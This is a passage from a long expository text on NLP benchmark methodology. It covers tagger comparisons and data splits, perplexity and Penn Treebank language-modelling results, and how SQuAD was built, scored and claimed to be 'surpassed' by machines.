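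The threshold largely determines these answers. Szymański and Gorman chose 0.2 points to match the earlier confidence intervals, and Stanford's lead of 0.13 points is smaller than that. For future work they recommended a threshold based on how much human annotators differ, or on how many errors a later program can tolerate. Under the first option, all six taggers would count as equivalent, because annotators of the treebank disagreed on more than 3% of words and only 1.28 points separate Flair from TnT.

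The method also assumes that the datasets are a representative sample of the texts of interest. The treebank and OntoNotes contain many of the same *Journal* articles, so they provide little evidence of how large the gap would be on email or fiction. Søgaard and colleagues considered their own results evidence against this assumption.

### How neural training used up the development set

Neither random splits nor a better statistical test prevents researchers from choosing a system by its test score. In *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, van der Goot (2021) argued that neural networks had made this more common. A neural network usually goes through the training set many times. After each pass, known as an epoch, the training program measures the network on the development set, and it keeps the version that scored highest. This makes the development set part of training, so each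 version's development score is too high.

Researchers who then want to compare ten designs can use these inflated scores or the test set. Van der Goot checked what they did in 100 randomly selected papers from the 2010 and 2020 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In 2010, half the papers tested fewer than four new models on the test set, but in 2020 only a quarter did. If a test set could support 1,000 evaluations before its scores became unreliable, it would last for 500 papers that tested two models each, but only 100 papers that tested ten.

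He proposes adding a fourth data split, the tune set, for choosing the best epoch. Researchers can then compare designs on the development set and keep the test set for the final result. This leaves less data for training, but they can add the tune set back for the final training run and use the development set to choose the epoch.

Van der Goot tried this with two neural parsers on treebanks for nine languages. The tune set often led to different settings, but none of the differences in test score was significant. A tune set is meant to make development scores more trustworthy, not to produce a better parser, so this result does not count against it. But the experiment also gives no direct evidence that tune sets slow down overfitting to test sets, an effect that would take many papers and several years to observe.

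### Taggers on new sentences

Wahde and his co-authors built a test set from example sentences in Wiktionary, an online dictionary. Each sentence has one tagged word, and the tag comes from the dictionary's section for that word's part of speech. They removed ambiguous cases by hand and kept a sentence only if at least one of four well-known taggers got the word wrong, which left 2,227 sentences. They tested Flair, a tagger they hadn't used in the selection, and it got 86.8% right, compared with 97.2% on sentences from the Penn Treebank and 94.9% on the Brown Corpus. All three tests used a shorter list of tags.

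The test fairly shows that Flair shares the weaknesses of other taggers. It tagged "bus" as a noun in "He was hired to bus tables" and "lit" as a noun in "He walked down the lit corridor", though it got the second sentence right when "dark" replaced "lit". But the drop of ten points is weak evidence of how Flair performs on ordinary text, because at least one tagger had already tagged each sentence wrongly. The treebank score may also be too high, since the sentences came at random from the whole treebank, including the parts used for training.

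In *Part-of-speech taggers' performance reduces on novel data sets*, Suvanto reported that the same neural tagger scored 94.6% on a second collection of difficult but unambiguous sentences. She also tried to correct its output with automatically generated rules, such as one that changes a noun tag to a verb tag after a pronoun and an adverb, as in "She then helloes me back". On part of the Wiktionary set, the rules raised the tagger's accuracy only from 88.5% to 88.8%.

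Small differences in scores are still hard to interpret when the tagger is a large language model. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 98.5% on English web text, one point more than a specialised program called UDPipe. On an older release of the same treebank, GPT-4o scored 98.1%, so the choice of release changed its score by 0.4 points, three times Stanford's lead over LAPOS. These scores are also based on a shorter list of tags than the Penn Treebank's, so they do not show that GPT-4o is better than Flair.

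Researchers working on Latin face the same difficulty. *LAMB* (2026), which introduces a language model for Latin, observes that most Latin models have tagging accuracies within a few points of one another. Poor training settings or chance could decide their ranking. One earlier group trained its taggers for 20 epochs and another for 15, with different learning rates, so their scores reflect those choices as well as the quality of the language models.

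### Which remedy answers which problem

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of this literature, advises researchers to choose a split that suits the purpose of the evaluation. The remedies proposed for tagging address different problems, and each has drawbacks.

| Possible problem | Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is due to chance | McNemar's test | Covers only similar text, and treats words as independent |
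| The lead depends on one division of the data | Repeated random splits | Many training runs, with the same articles in training and test sets |
| The lead is too small to matter | A threshold for practical equivalence | Somebody has to justify the threshold |
| Researchers chose the system by its test score | A tune set, or a hidden test set | Less training data, or an organiser to run the tests |
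| The tagger will meet a different kind of text | New samples from several sources | More annotation, with consistent guidelines |
| The reference tags are wrong | New annotation | Older scores are no longer comparable |

Adversarial splits can replace new samples when nobody can pay for more annotation, but they expose weaknesses better than they predict scores. McNemar's test is the easiest remedy because it requires no retraining, but it requires each tagger's answer for every word. Papers usually published only the total, so Gorman and Bedrick had to rebuild the taggers before they could test a difference of 170 words.

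## Language modelling on the Penn Treebank

Researchers also used the treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text for language modelling, which ignores the tags and trees. In this task, a program reads a text from left to right and estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. A speech recogniser can use these estimates to choose "I will be back soonish" over "I will be bassoon dish", an example from Jurafsky and Martin. The task needs no annotators, because the next word in the text is the correct answer.

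### Perplexity

Several words are usually reasonable continuations, so it would be too crude to count how often a model's first guess is right. Researchers score the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per word:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*K*) × Σ ln *P*(*wᵢ* | earlier words) ),

where *K* is the number of words in the test set and *wᵢ* is the *i*th word. Suppose a model gives the three words of a very short test set probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1,000, or 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower is better, and a model that gave 10,000 words the same probability every time would have a perplexity of 10,000.

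Differences in perplexity are easy to misread because equal drops can reflect different gains in cross-entropy, the average negative log probability per word. Cross-entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fall in perplexity from 100 to 80 lowers it by ln(100/80), or about 0.22 nats per word, while a fall from 40 to 20, also 20 points, lowers it by 0.69 nats. *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* (Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues, 2011) points out a similar problem with percentages. Cutting perplexity by 20% reduces cross-entropy by 4.8% if the model started at 100, but by only 3.6% if it started at 500.

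Perplexity is also only a substitute for testing a model in use. Jurafsky and Martin recommend putting two models into, say, a speech recogniser and comparing the transcriptions, but this is often expensive.

### The 10,000-word version of the text

Around 2010, Tomáš Mikolov of Brno University of Technology popularised a version of the treebank with about 930,000 words for training, 74,000 for development and 82,000 for testing, divided by section as described earlier. All words are in lower case, most punctuation is removed, and the letter N replaces every number. The 10,000 most frequent words remain, and a single "unknown" symbol replaces all the others, which make up 4.8% of the text. One sentence in the development set consists of the unknown symbol followed by "'s ghost sometimes runs through the e ring dressed like gen. noriega". A model can predict this sentence well without predicting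 the word that the symbol replaced.

This version predates *Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010), which later papers usually credit for it. Chelba and Jelinek used the same sections, the same number of words and a 10,000-word vocabulary in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Language Modeling* (1998). They were working on speech recognition, and *Probabilistic top-down parsing and language modeling* describes their text as a more "speech-like" version of the treebank. Their model parsed each sentence as it went along, at about 200 words a minute, which limited them to a million words of training text. Researchers kept this limit for later models that were much faster. In *Extensions of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues (2011) state that they processed the data exactly as earlier researchers had. Mikolov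 made the benchmark easier to use by putting the prepared files on his web page, along with a free program for training recurrent networks.

With these files, every group had the same training text, test text and vocabulary, which Mikolov and colleagues called "quite rare" in language modelling. The shared setup let them directly compare more than a dozen kinds of model, using results that other researchers had sent them.

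The vocabulary affects how hard the task is. If it contained only the unknown symbol, every model would have a perfect perplexity of 1. More realistically, consider a model with a perplexity of 100 on Mikolov's version. If it also had to predict the rare word behind each unknown symbol, and typically gave the right one a probability of 1 in 1,000, its loss would rise by 0.048 × ln 1,000, or about 0.33 nats per word. Its perplexity would then be about 139, even though it would be no worse at predicting the other 95% of the text. Perplexities measured with different vocabularies therefore cannot be used to rank models.

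### From 167 to 20.5

The table gives some of the scores on the test set.

| Model | Year | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram | 1998 | 167.1 |
| 5-gram with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 2011 | 141.2 |
| Recurrent network | 2011 | 124.7 |
| Combination of many models | 2011 | 79.4 |
| LSTM without dropout | 2014 | 114.5 |
| Large LSTM with dropout | 2014 | 78.4 |
| Large LSTM with variational dropout | 2015 | 73.4 |
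| LSTM with a pointer | 2016 | 70.9 |
| AWD-LSTM | 2017 | 57.3 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 20.5 |

A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, and a 5-gram model from the four before it. Kneser-Ney smoothing reserves some probability for sequences absent from the training set. Chelba and Jelinek illustrate the weakness of such models with a sentence that begins "the contract ended with a loss of 7 cents after trading". The best clue to "after" is "ended", but a trigram model uses only "7 cents". Their model used the grammatical structure of the sentence to find "ended", and lowered the trigram's perplexity from 167.1 to 158.3.

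A recurrent neural network carries information forward from word to word, so there is no fixed limit on how many earlier words can affect its predictions. Mikolov and colleagues got a perplexity of 124.7 from one such network and 79.4 by combining more than 20 of them with other kinds of model. An earlier combination scored 83.5, but they chose its model weights on the test set because they did not have every model's results on the development set. They argued that this made little difference because the two sets were so similar. To get 79.4, they used a method that adjusts the weights as it processes the text and needs no development data.

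Recurrent networks also brought gains on a larger corpus than the Penn Treebank. Mikolov and colleagues trained models on 37 million words of newspaper text and used them in a speech recogniser for *Journal* sentences. The word error rate fell from 17.2% with the 5-gram model to 14.4% with recurrent networks.

A long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a recurrent network that learns when to keep and when to overwrite stored information. Large LSTMs overfitted the treebank's small training set. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) reduced this overfitting with dropout, which disables a random part of the network at each training step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one part. Earlier attempts to use dropout had disrupted the network's memory, so they applied it only to the connections between layers, not to those that carry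 information from word to word. They could then use 1,500 units per layer instead of 200, and a single network's perplexity fell from 114.5 to 78.4, slightly better than Mikolov's combination of models.

Much of the progress over the next three years came from refining the same idea. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) introduced variational dropout, which disables the same units at every word of a sequence and can therefore be applied to the memory connections. It scored 73.4 by averaging 1,000 runs of the network on the test set, and 75.2 without averaging. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) introduced AWD-LSTM, which disables individual weights within the memory connections. These scores measured how well a network avoided overfitting the 930,000 training words at least as much as how well it represented English.

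OpenAI did not train GPT-2 or GPT-3 on the treebank's training set. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) describes GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-2 predicts pieces of words from a different vocabulary, so its perplexity per piece would not be comparable with the older scores. OpenAI therefore added up the log probabilities over the whole test set and divided by the original number of words. This makes the units match, but the task still differs, because GPT-2 must allow for any string of characters, while the older models chose among only 10,000 words. GPT-2 also had to predict the unknown symbol, which occurred only 26 times in its training text. Undoing some of the benchmarks' odd formatting before scoring lowered its perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

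Despite these handicaps, the largest GPT-2 scored 35.8, compared with a previous best of 46.5. The smallest, with 117 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training), scored 65.9, so web text alone was not enough to beat a good LSTM trained on the treebank. GPT-3 reached 20.5, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Perplexity fell by more than twice as many points between the 5-gram model and AWD-LSTM as between AWD-LSTM and GPT-3. Measured in nats per word, however, the second improvement was larger, at 1.03 compared with 0.90.

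### What happened when every design got the same tuning

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that new designs had contributed less to successive record scores than it seemed. They compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two newer recurrent networks, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and the NAS network. The RHN updates its memory in several steps for each word. A search program had tried thousands of designs and chosen the NAS network for its performance on the treebank.

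Melis and his co-authors gave each design the same total number of parameters, either 10 million or 24 million, and very similar forms of dropout. They then used Google Vizier, a program that chooses settings for each trial based on the results of earlier ones, to tune the learning rate, the amount of dropout in different parts of the network, the penalty on large weights, and the share of parameters used to represent words. Vizier scored each trial by perplexity on the development set and needed about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM. Trying every combination of five values for six settings would take 5⁶, or 15,625, trials, although Melis and his co-authors give about half that number.

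The table compares their test perplexities with the best earlier results they list for each design. Those earlier networks had 28, 24 and 54 million parameters respectively.

| Design | Earlier score | Tuned, 10 million | Tuned, 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 | 62.7 | 59.7 |

In the earlier results the LSTM came last, but after equal tuning it came first at both sizes. Even the small LSTM beat the large RHN. All three designs improved on their earlier scores, the LSTM by far the most. Melis and his co-authors thought the most likely reason was that the RHN's developers had already tuned it extensively, which is almost unavoidable while building a new model. The developers of NAS had also run a systematic search over its settings.

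To find out how much of this could be chance, they retrained the best networks from different random starting points. The results varied by the equivalent of about 0.4 points of perplexity, and by almost as much when they reused the same starting point, because the graphics processor does not always add numbers in the same order. Allowing for other sources of noise, they suggested treating a perplexity gap of 1.0 as a reliable difference between models trained this way.

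By that standard the LSTM clearly beat the RHN, but its lead over NAS is less certain. Melis and his co-authors tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but tried each rival at only one depth. With 24 million parameters, the one-layer and two-layer LSTMs scored 59.5 and 59.6, about the same as NAS. The winning LSTM was also a slight variant that limits the values in the network's memory. An ordinary four-layer LSTM scored 61.3, behind NAS. However, an ordinary one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 58.9, well ahead of both rivals of that size.

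On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the large LSTM scored 65.9, NAS 69.8 and the RHN 75.6. NAS did worse against the LSTM there than it had on the treebank. Melis and his co-authors suspected that its design had overfitted to the treebank, but they wanted results from deeper versions before concluding this. On a third dataset, where the networks predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time, the LSTM and the RHN performed equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the newer designs had no real advantage than that the LSTM is the best of the three.

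All the earlier scores came from the same training, development and test sets, but the ranking was still wrong, because a standard split does not ensure that methods are tuned equally. When researchers copy an older method's score into a table beside their own, they compare a method they have spent months adjusting with one that somebody else adjusted years ago, perhaps without tricks that have since become routine. One such trick is to use the same representation of each word for input and output. In most of the tests that Melis and his co-authors ran, this improved the score by five to six points, more than the gap between any two of the designs.

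Tuning every model equally takes a lot of computation, and they admitted that they had no practical solution. They suggested, among other things, creating "leagues" with a fixed computing budget per model, a limit that the standard data split does not set. Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting scores for each number of trials, which would reveal unequal budgets but not prevent them. Such measures were less necessary when neural networks first overtook *n*-gram models, because the differences were then too large for tuning to explain.

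### Larger corpora and the decline of the test

By 2016 the 10,000-word vocabulary had become a serious limitation. In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) wanted to test whether a model could predict a rare name that had occurred earlier in the same article. Their model could either choose a word from its vocabulary or use a pointer to copy one of the last 100 words. It reached a perplexity of 70.9 on the treebank, compared with 80.6 for the same network without the pointer. The pointer helped most with rare words, but the treebank has few of these left. Its text is also in lower case, which made names harder to recognise, since "integrated" could be the company Integrated or part of "integrated circuits".

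Merity and his co-authors therefore built WikiText from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". The dataset keeps capital letters, punctuation and numbers. Larger collections already existed, but some had restrictive licences, and another had its sentences in random order, so it could not be used to test memory across sentences.

| Corpus | Training words | Vocabulary | Unknown words |
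|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.93 million | 10,000 | 4.8% |
| WikiText-2 | 2.1 million | 33,278 | 2.6% |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 267,735 | 0.4% |

Tuning also affected scores on the new corpora. Merity and his co-authors chose the settings for their WikiText-2 models on the treebank. Melis and his co-authors found that a large one-layer LSTM with settings from the treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2, while one tuned on WikiText-2 had 65.9. If the first models tested on a new benchmark are not tuned on it, their scores can make later progress look larger than it was.

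Large pretrained models then removed the main reason for a common training set. GPT-3's developers could still test it on the treebank because the treebank's text predates the modern internet. They dropped four Wikipedia-based tests because all of their text was in GPT-3's training data, and a fifth test because most of its text was. The treebank's age is an imperfect safeguard against such overlap, since Mikolov's prepared files had been on the web for years. Newer tests also cover much more varied text. *The Pile* (2021) introduces an 800-gigabyte collection and reports the perplexity of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on each of its parts. It scores each document separately, while researchers commonly join documents into one long text, so comparing perplexities still requires agreement on such details.

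Perplexity has outlasted the treebank's role as a standard benchmark, and in 2025 Jurafsky and Martin still described it as the standard measure of language models, including large ones, apart from any application. The treebank version remains practical for trying out ideas on small amounts of text, since even in 2014 the large LSTM took only a day to train on one graphics processor. Researchers also still use it when compressing large language models, because a rise in perplexity quickly indicates how much a smaller version has lost. They compare two versions of one model with the same vocabulary, so the treebank's odd formatting affects both alike.

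## SQuAD: how it was made and how systems reached the human score

The Penn Treebank also gave researchers a reason to build large datasets for other tasks. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) argued that large, realistic datasets had played a critical role in advancing fields, citing the treebank in parsing and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in object recognition. Reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a text, had no dataset that was both large and good.

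Before SQuAD, the good reading-comprehension datasets were small. MCTest, for example, had 2,640 multiple-choice questions about children's stories, too few to train a neural network. Researchers had also built large datasets that were partly artificial, such as one of 1.4 million questions that a program made from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles by deleting a name from a summary of each article and asking for the missing name. Other researchers had found that these questions required less reasoning than people had thought, and that systems had little room left to improve on them. SQuAD was about 40 times the size of MCTest, and people wrote all of its questions.

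### Building the dataset

Rajpurkar and his co-authors, all at Stanford University, started from the top 10,000 articles of English Wikipedia, ranked by the links between articles. They picked 536 of these at random, removed images and tables, and extracted 23,215 paragraphs. The SQuAD paper gives a minimum paragraph length of 500 characters, but *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team adopted this rule midway, so the dataset also contains shorter paragraphs.

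Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions. They had to live in the United States or Canada and have a good record on at least 1,000 earlier tasks. They earned $9 an hour and spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the shortest piece of text that answered each one. For example, a worker who read that precipitation "falls under gravity" asked "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted "gravity". The instructions encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words, and the web page disabled copying and pasting.

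This produced 107,785 questions. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the paragraph. This rules out questions that call for a summary or an opinion, but it lets a program mark the answers without anything like the 60 principles of interpretation that ATIS needed. Unlike in a multiple-choice test, a system has no short list of answers to pick from, and a paragraph of 120 words contains 7,260 possible spans.

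The team randomly assigned about 80% of the articles to training and 10% each to development and testing. In version 1.1, the one most researchers used, the training set has 87,599 questions, the development set 10,570 and the test set 9,533. At least two more crowdworkers answered each question in the development and test sets, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. For 2.6% of these questions, at least one of the additional workers marked the question as unanswerable.

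How much reading the questions required is debatable. Rajpurkar and his co-authors examined 192 of them and found some difference in wording or grammar between every question and the sentence that answered it. About 14% required combining several sentences. In *NewsQA* (2016), Trischler, Wang and colleagues labelled 1,000 SQuAD questions and judged that 39.8% could be answered by matching words. They also wrote a simple program that chose the sentence sharing the most words with the question, giving rare words more weight. It found the right sentence for 79.4% of SQuAD questions.

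The people who wrote SQuAD's questions could see the answer, which made it easy to rephrase a sentence as a question. For NewsQA, a dataset about CNN articles, Trischler and his co-authors showed the question writers only the headline and summary points. The same program found the right sentence for only 35.4% of those questions. NewsQA's articles are longer, but the difference remained when the researchers joined SQuAD passages to match that length.

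### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of questions for which the system's answer is identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For one question,

precision = shared words / words in the system's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

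and F1 combines them as in parsing. Another question about precipitation asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the reference answer is "within a cloud". Suppose a system answers "a cloud". Without the articles, the comparison is between "cloud" and "within cloud", so exact match is 0. Precision is 1/1, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

If another worker had highlighted just "cloud", the system would get full marks on both measures, because only the best-matching reference counts. The final F1 is the average over all questions, so a long answer has no more weight than a short one, unlike in parsing.

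Partial credit is useful when two answers differ by an unimportant word, but F1 also gives it when the word is important. If the reference is "19 October 1512" and a system picks "12 October 1512" from elsewhere in the paragraph, two of the three words match and F1 is again 0.67, although the answer is wrong.

### A test set that only Stanford could see

Every laboratory that bought the Penn Treebank had section 23 and its correct trees. Stanford published SQuAD's training and development sets for free but never released the test set, so a team that wanted an official score had to submit its program.

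*CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) explains how systems were scored through CodaLab, an online platform for running experiments. A team uploaded its code, with a package containing the software it needed and the command that started it, and ran it on the public development set. The organisers then repeated the run on the hidden test set, and the score went onto a public leaderboard.

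This arrangement prevented teams from training on the test questions, using their test errors to fix their systems, or calculating their own scores in a favourable way. Unlike ATIS, which had new questions in each round, SQuAD kept one test set, so a system from 2021 could be compared directly with one from 2016. The organisers could also rerun old programs on new questions, as Miller and colleagues later did with more than 100 old programs.

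Because the test set was secret, outsiders could not check its answers for mistakes or compare two systems question by question, as McNemar's test requires. Even Miller and colleagues could not give confidence intervals for the original test scores. Adaptive overfitting was also still possible, since each submission returned a score and every team could see from the leaderboard which ideas had worked.

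The competition was easy to join. In early 2017, 162 teams of one to three students from a Stanford course spent four weeks on SQuAD and ran their programs on the hidden test set. The best program had an F1 of 77.5, which would have been among the top three on the public leaderboard three months earlier.

### From 51 to 95

The table starts with the first model from the 2016 paper, then lists some of the test scores on Stanford's leaderboard. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained models.

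| System | Date | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Stanford) | 2016 | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| Match-LSTM (Singapore Management University) | August 2016 | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| BiDAF (Allen Institute and University of Washington) | November 2016 | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, ensemble (Allen Institute) | November 2017 | 81.0 | 87.4 |
| r-net+, ensemble (Microsoft) | 3 January 2018 | 82.7 | 88.5 |
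| SLQA+, ensemble (Alibaba) | 5 January 2018 | 82.4 | 88.6 |
| nlnet, ensemble (Microsoft) | 26 September 2018 | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| BERT, ensemble (Google) | 5 October 2018 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| XLNet (Google and Carnegie Mellon) | May 2019 | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| *Human score on the leaderboard* | | *82.3* | *91.2* |

Stanford's own model considered only spans that a parser had marked as constituents, and chose among them using 180 million features, such as pairs of words from the question and the passage. Only 77.3% of the correct answers in the development set were constituents, so it could not answer the rest exactly. It picked a span in the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so it mainly had difficulty finding where the answer began and ended. It also overfitted, with an F1 of 91.7 on the training set and 51.0 on the development set. Rajpurkar and his co-authors tested it on version 1.0 of the data,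 but reported that another system scored about the same on both versions.

Match-LSTM needed no parser. One LSTM network processed the passage and another the question. A third went through the passage again, comparing each word with the most relevant parts of the question. A pointer then selected the first and last words of the answer, so any span was possible. Match-LSTM raised F1 by almost 20 points within months of the dataset's release.

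Some of the later gains came from pre-training on outside text, as they had in parsing. SQuAD's rules allowed this, and ELMo, BERT and XLNet were all pre-trained. BERT was the first single model on the leaderboard to pass the human score on both measures, with 85.1 and 91.8. After XLNet, progress nearly stopped. The best entry of 2021 had an F1 of 95.7, only 0.6 points higher than XLNet's. A Princeton NLP lecture described SQuAD as "almost solved".

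### January 2018: "machines surpass humans"

Microsoft and Alibaba made the news with the first entries to pass the human exact-match score. Microsoft announced that its team in Asia had reached "the human parity milestone". Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, went further, calling the result "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an article from the company's own news service, Alizila. Both companies wanted to be first. Microsoft pointed out that it had submitted its model two days before Alibaba, and Alibaba replied that Microsoft's results had become final a day after its own.

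Many news reports dropped the qualifications. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) carried a Bloomberg story that said Alibaba's program had answered more than 100,000 questions. The whole dataset is that size, but most of it is training material, and the score covers only the 9,533 test questions. CNN reported that computers were "getting better than humans at reading". Even a sceptical article in The Next Web (2018) said the programs searched all of Wikipedia, when they received one paragraph per question.

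On those 9,533 questions, the human score of 82.304 corresponds to 7,846 exact matches. Alibaba's system had 7,859 and Microsoft's had 7,879, so they led by 13 and 33 questions. By McNemar's test, a lead of 33 would be significant only if Microsoft's system and the crowdworkers differed in correctness on fewer than about 280 questions. Each missed more than 1,650, so nearly all of their misses would have had to be on the same questions. The leads were therefore almost certainly too small to show that either system was better than the crowdworkers.

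Both systems were also still almost three points behind people on F1, although they matched a reference answer exactly as often. The leaderboard scores imply that people's inexact answers had an average F1 of about 0.50, compared with 0.34 for Microsoft's system. People more often chose the right part of the text but included a word too many or too few, while the system more often chose the wrong part. XLNet's inexact answers were about as close as people's, with an average F1 of 0.51.

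Researchers objected mainly that SQuAD tested a narrow skill. Percy Liang, one of its creators, told *The Verge* that a system asked when somebody was born could detect the word "when" and look for a date (*No, machines can't read better than humans*, 2018). He considered even elementary-school comprehension tests harder, because they include questions about why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, wrote on Twitter that SQuAD showed "machines can highlight relevant passages in text, not that they understand those passages".

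In a *Washington Post* report carried by Valley News, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute called the systems brittle, since small changes to a paragraph could lead to very bad answers. Stephen Merity, who helped create WikiText, called the result an "amazing achievement" but thought it "madness" to call it superhuman. He objected that the models had no way to signal that a paragraph did not contain the answer. Researchers had already tested for brittleness by adding misleading sentences to passages, and Stanford addressed Merity's objection later in 2018 with SQuAD 2.0.

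Microsoft's announcement included a similar caveat. Ming Zhou, a manager at the laboratory that built its system, said that people were still much better at understanding the complexity and nuance of language. The critics did not dispute that the systems had improved. Pranav Rajpurkar said that before SQuAD, nobody could have said for certain that computers would ever answer factual questions about Wikipedia as well as people do. This narrower claim is easier to defend than Luo Si's, but it still depends on what "as well as people" means.

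### What the human score measured

Rajpurkar and his co-authors calculated SQuAD's human score from crowdworkers' answers, without seeking out good readers. They took the second answer collected for each question and marked it as if it came from a system, using the remaining answers as references. The score measures how closely one crowdworker agreed with others. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told *The Verge* that the score was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities.

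Most disagreements between workers were about how much text to highlight. One worker might select "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", though both understood the text. A system can learn the workers' habits from 87,599 training examples, as taggers learned the habits of the treebank's annotators. The workers received no feedback and may never have seen how others answered. At the suggested pace, they had 24 seconds per question and earned 6 cents for each. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, suggest that such pay may have lowered the human score, but they did not test this experimentally.

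The method also gave systems an advantage. It took the human answer from the reference answers and marked it against the others, so a person had one fewer reference to match than a system did. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One worker answered "Edinburgh" and two others "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score. A system that answered "Edinburgh" would have received full marks, because that worker's answer was one of its references.

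There were at least three versions of the human score. The 2016 paper gives an exact match of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8 on the test set. The leaderboard lists 82.3 and 91.2 and cites the same paper for them. The most likely reason for the increase is that Stanford cleaned the data for version 1.1, correcting the spacing in answers and removing malformed ones. In version 1.0, humans scored an F1 of 90.5 on the development set but only 86.8 on the test set, while the logistic regression model scored 51.0 on both. Faulty answers in the test set could explain the lower human score there. They would affect humans most, because the human answer being marked might itself be faulty, while a system's answer could still match another reference.

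The third version of the human score comes from Trischler and colleagues, who had four English speakers answer 1,000 questions from the development set and compared their answers with those of the second group of crowdworkers. Their exact match was 65.0 and their F1 was 80.7, almost ten points below the 90.5 that the 2016 paper reports for the same set. The two scores do not contradict each other, because they come from different people marked against different reference answers. Trischler and colleagues wanted to compare SQuAD with NewsQA, and it was sensible to use the same four people for both. This was less suitable for measuring how well people can do, because careful readers who had not learned SQuAD's style could lose marks for answering "in 1996" instead of "1996".

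The next table shows when the first system on the leaderboard passed each version.

| Version of the human score | Exact match | Passed | F1 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trischler and colleagues | 65.0 | October 2016 | 80.7 | January 2017 |
| 2016 paper, test set | 77.0 | July 2017 | 86.8 | November 2017 |
| Leaderboard | 82.3 | January 2018 | 91.2 | September 2018 |

Systems reached "human level" as early as October 2016 or as late as September 2018, depending on the version of the human score and the measure. The companies' announcements in January 2018 used the strictest of the three versions but the easier of its two measures. The Allen Institute had reached the 2016 paper's human F1 score two months earlier, but no system reached the leaderboard's human F1 score until the autumn.

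Even the strictest version of the human score was probably too low. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) acknowledged that scoring a single person's answers likely underestimates human accuracy. For SQuAD 2.0 they collected about five answers per question and took a majority vote. A majority vote is also a fairer comparison for an ensemble, which pools the answers of several models. In January 2018, Microsoft's and Alibaba's ensembles had been compared with one crowdworker per question, while their best single models scored only about 80 on exact match, below the human 82.3. When Miller and colleagues answered SQuAD questions themselves in 2020, after practising on 500 examples with feedback, they did about as well as XLNet.

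## What SQuAD systems had learned: shortcuts, added sentences and SQuAD 2.0

By January 2018, programs matched SQuAD's reference answers as often as a crowdworker did. That score does not measure how a program finds its answers, and several groups suspected that programs could find many of them from simple cues. They tested this by building a deliberately simple system, removing the question or the passage, and adding a misleading sentence.

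### Why the format invites shortcuts

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage, so a system only has to pick the span that fits best, without checking that the text supports it. The question writers were looking at the passage, so their questions often share words with the sentence that contains the answer. The question can also narrow the choice of spans, since "when" calls for a date and a paragraph may contain only one or two.

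Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give the example "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage says that building took place in many palaces and churches, then lists the best examples with their dates in brackets. A person would combine the two statements, but a program can get the correct answer, 1688–1692, by picking the date nearest to the words "St. Kazimierz Church".

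### A system built around the shortcut

Weissenborn and his co-authors designed two programs around this rule. The simpler one scored every span of up to ten words on how well its type suited the question and on how many of the question's words appeared nearby. It had an F1 of 56.2 on the development set, compared with 51.0 for Stanford's logistic regression.

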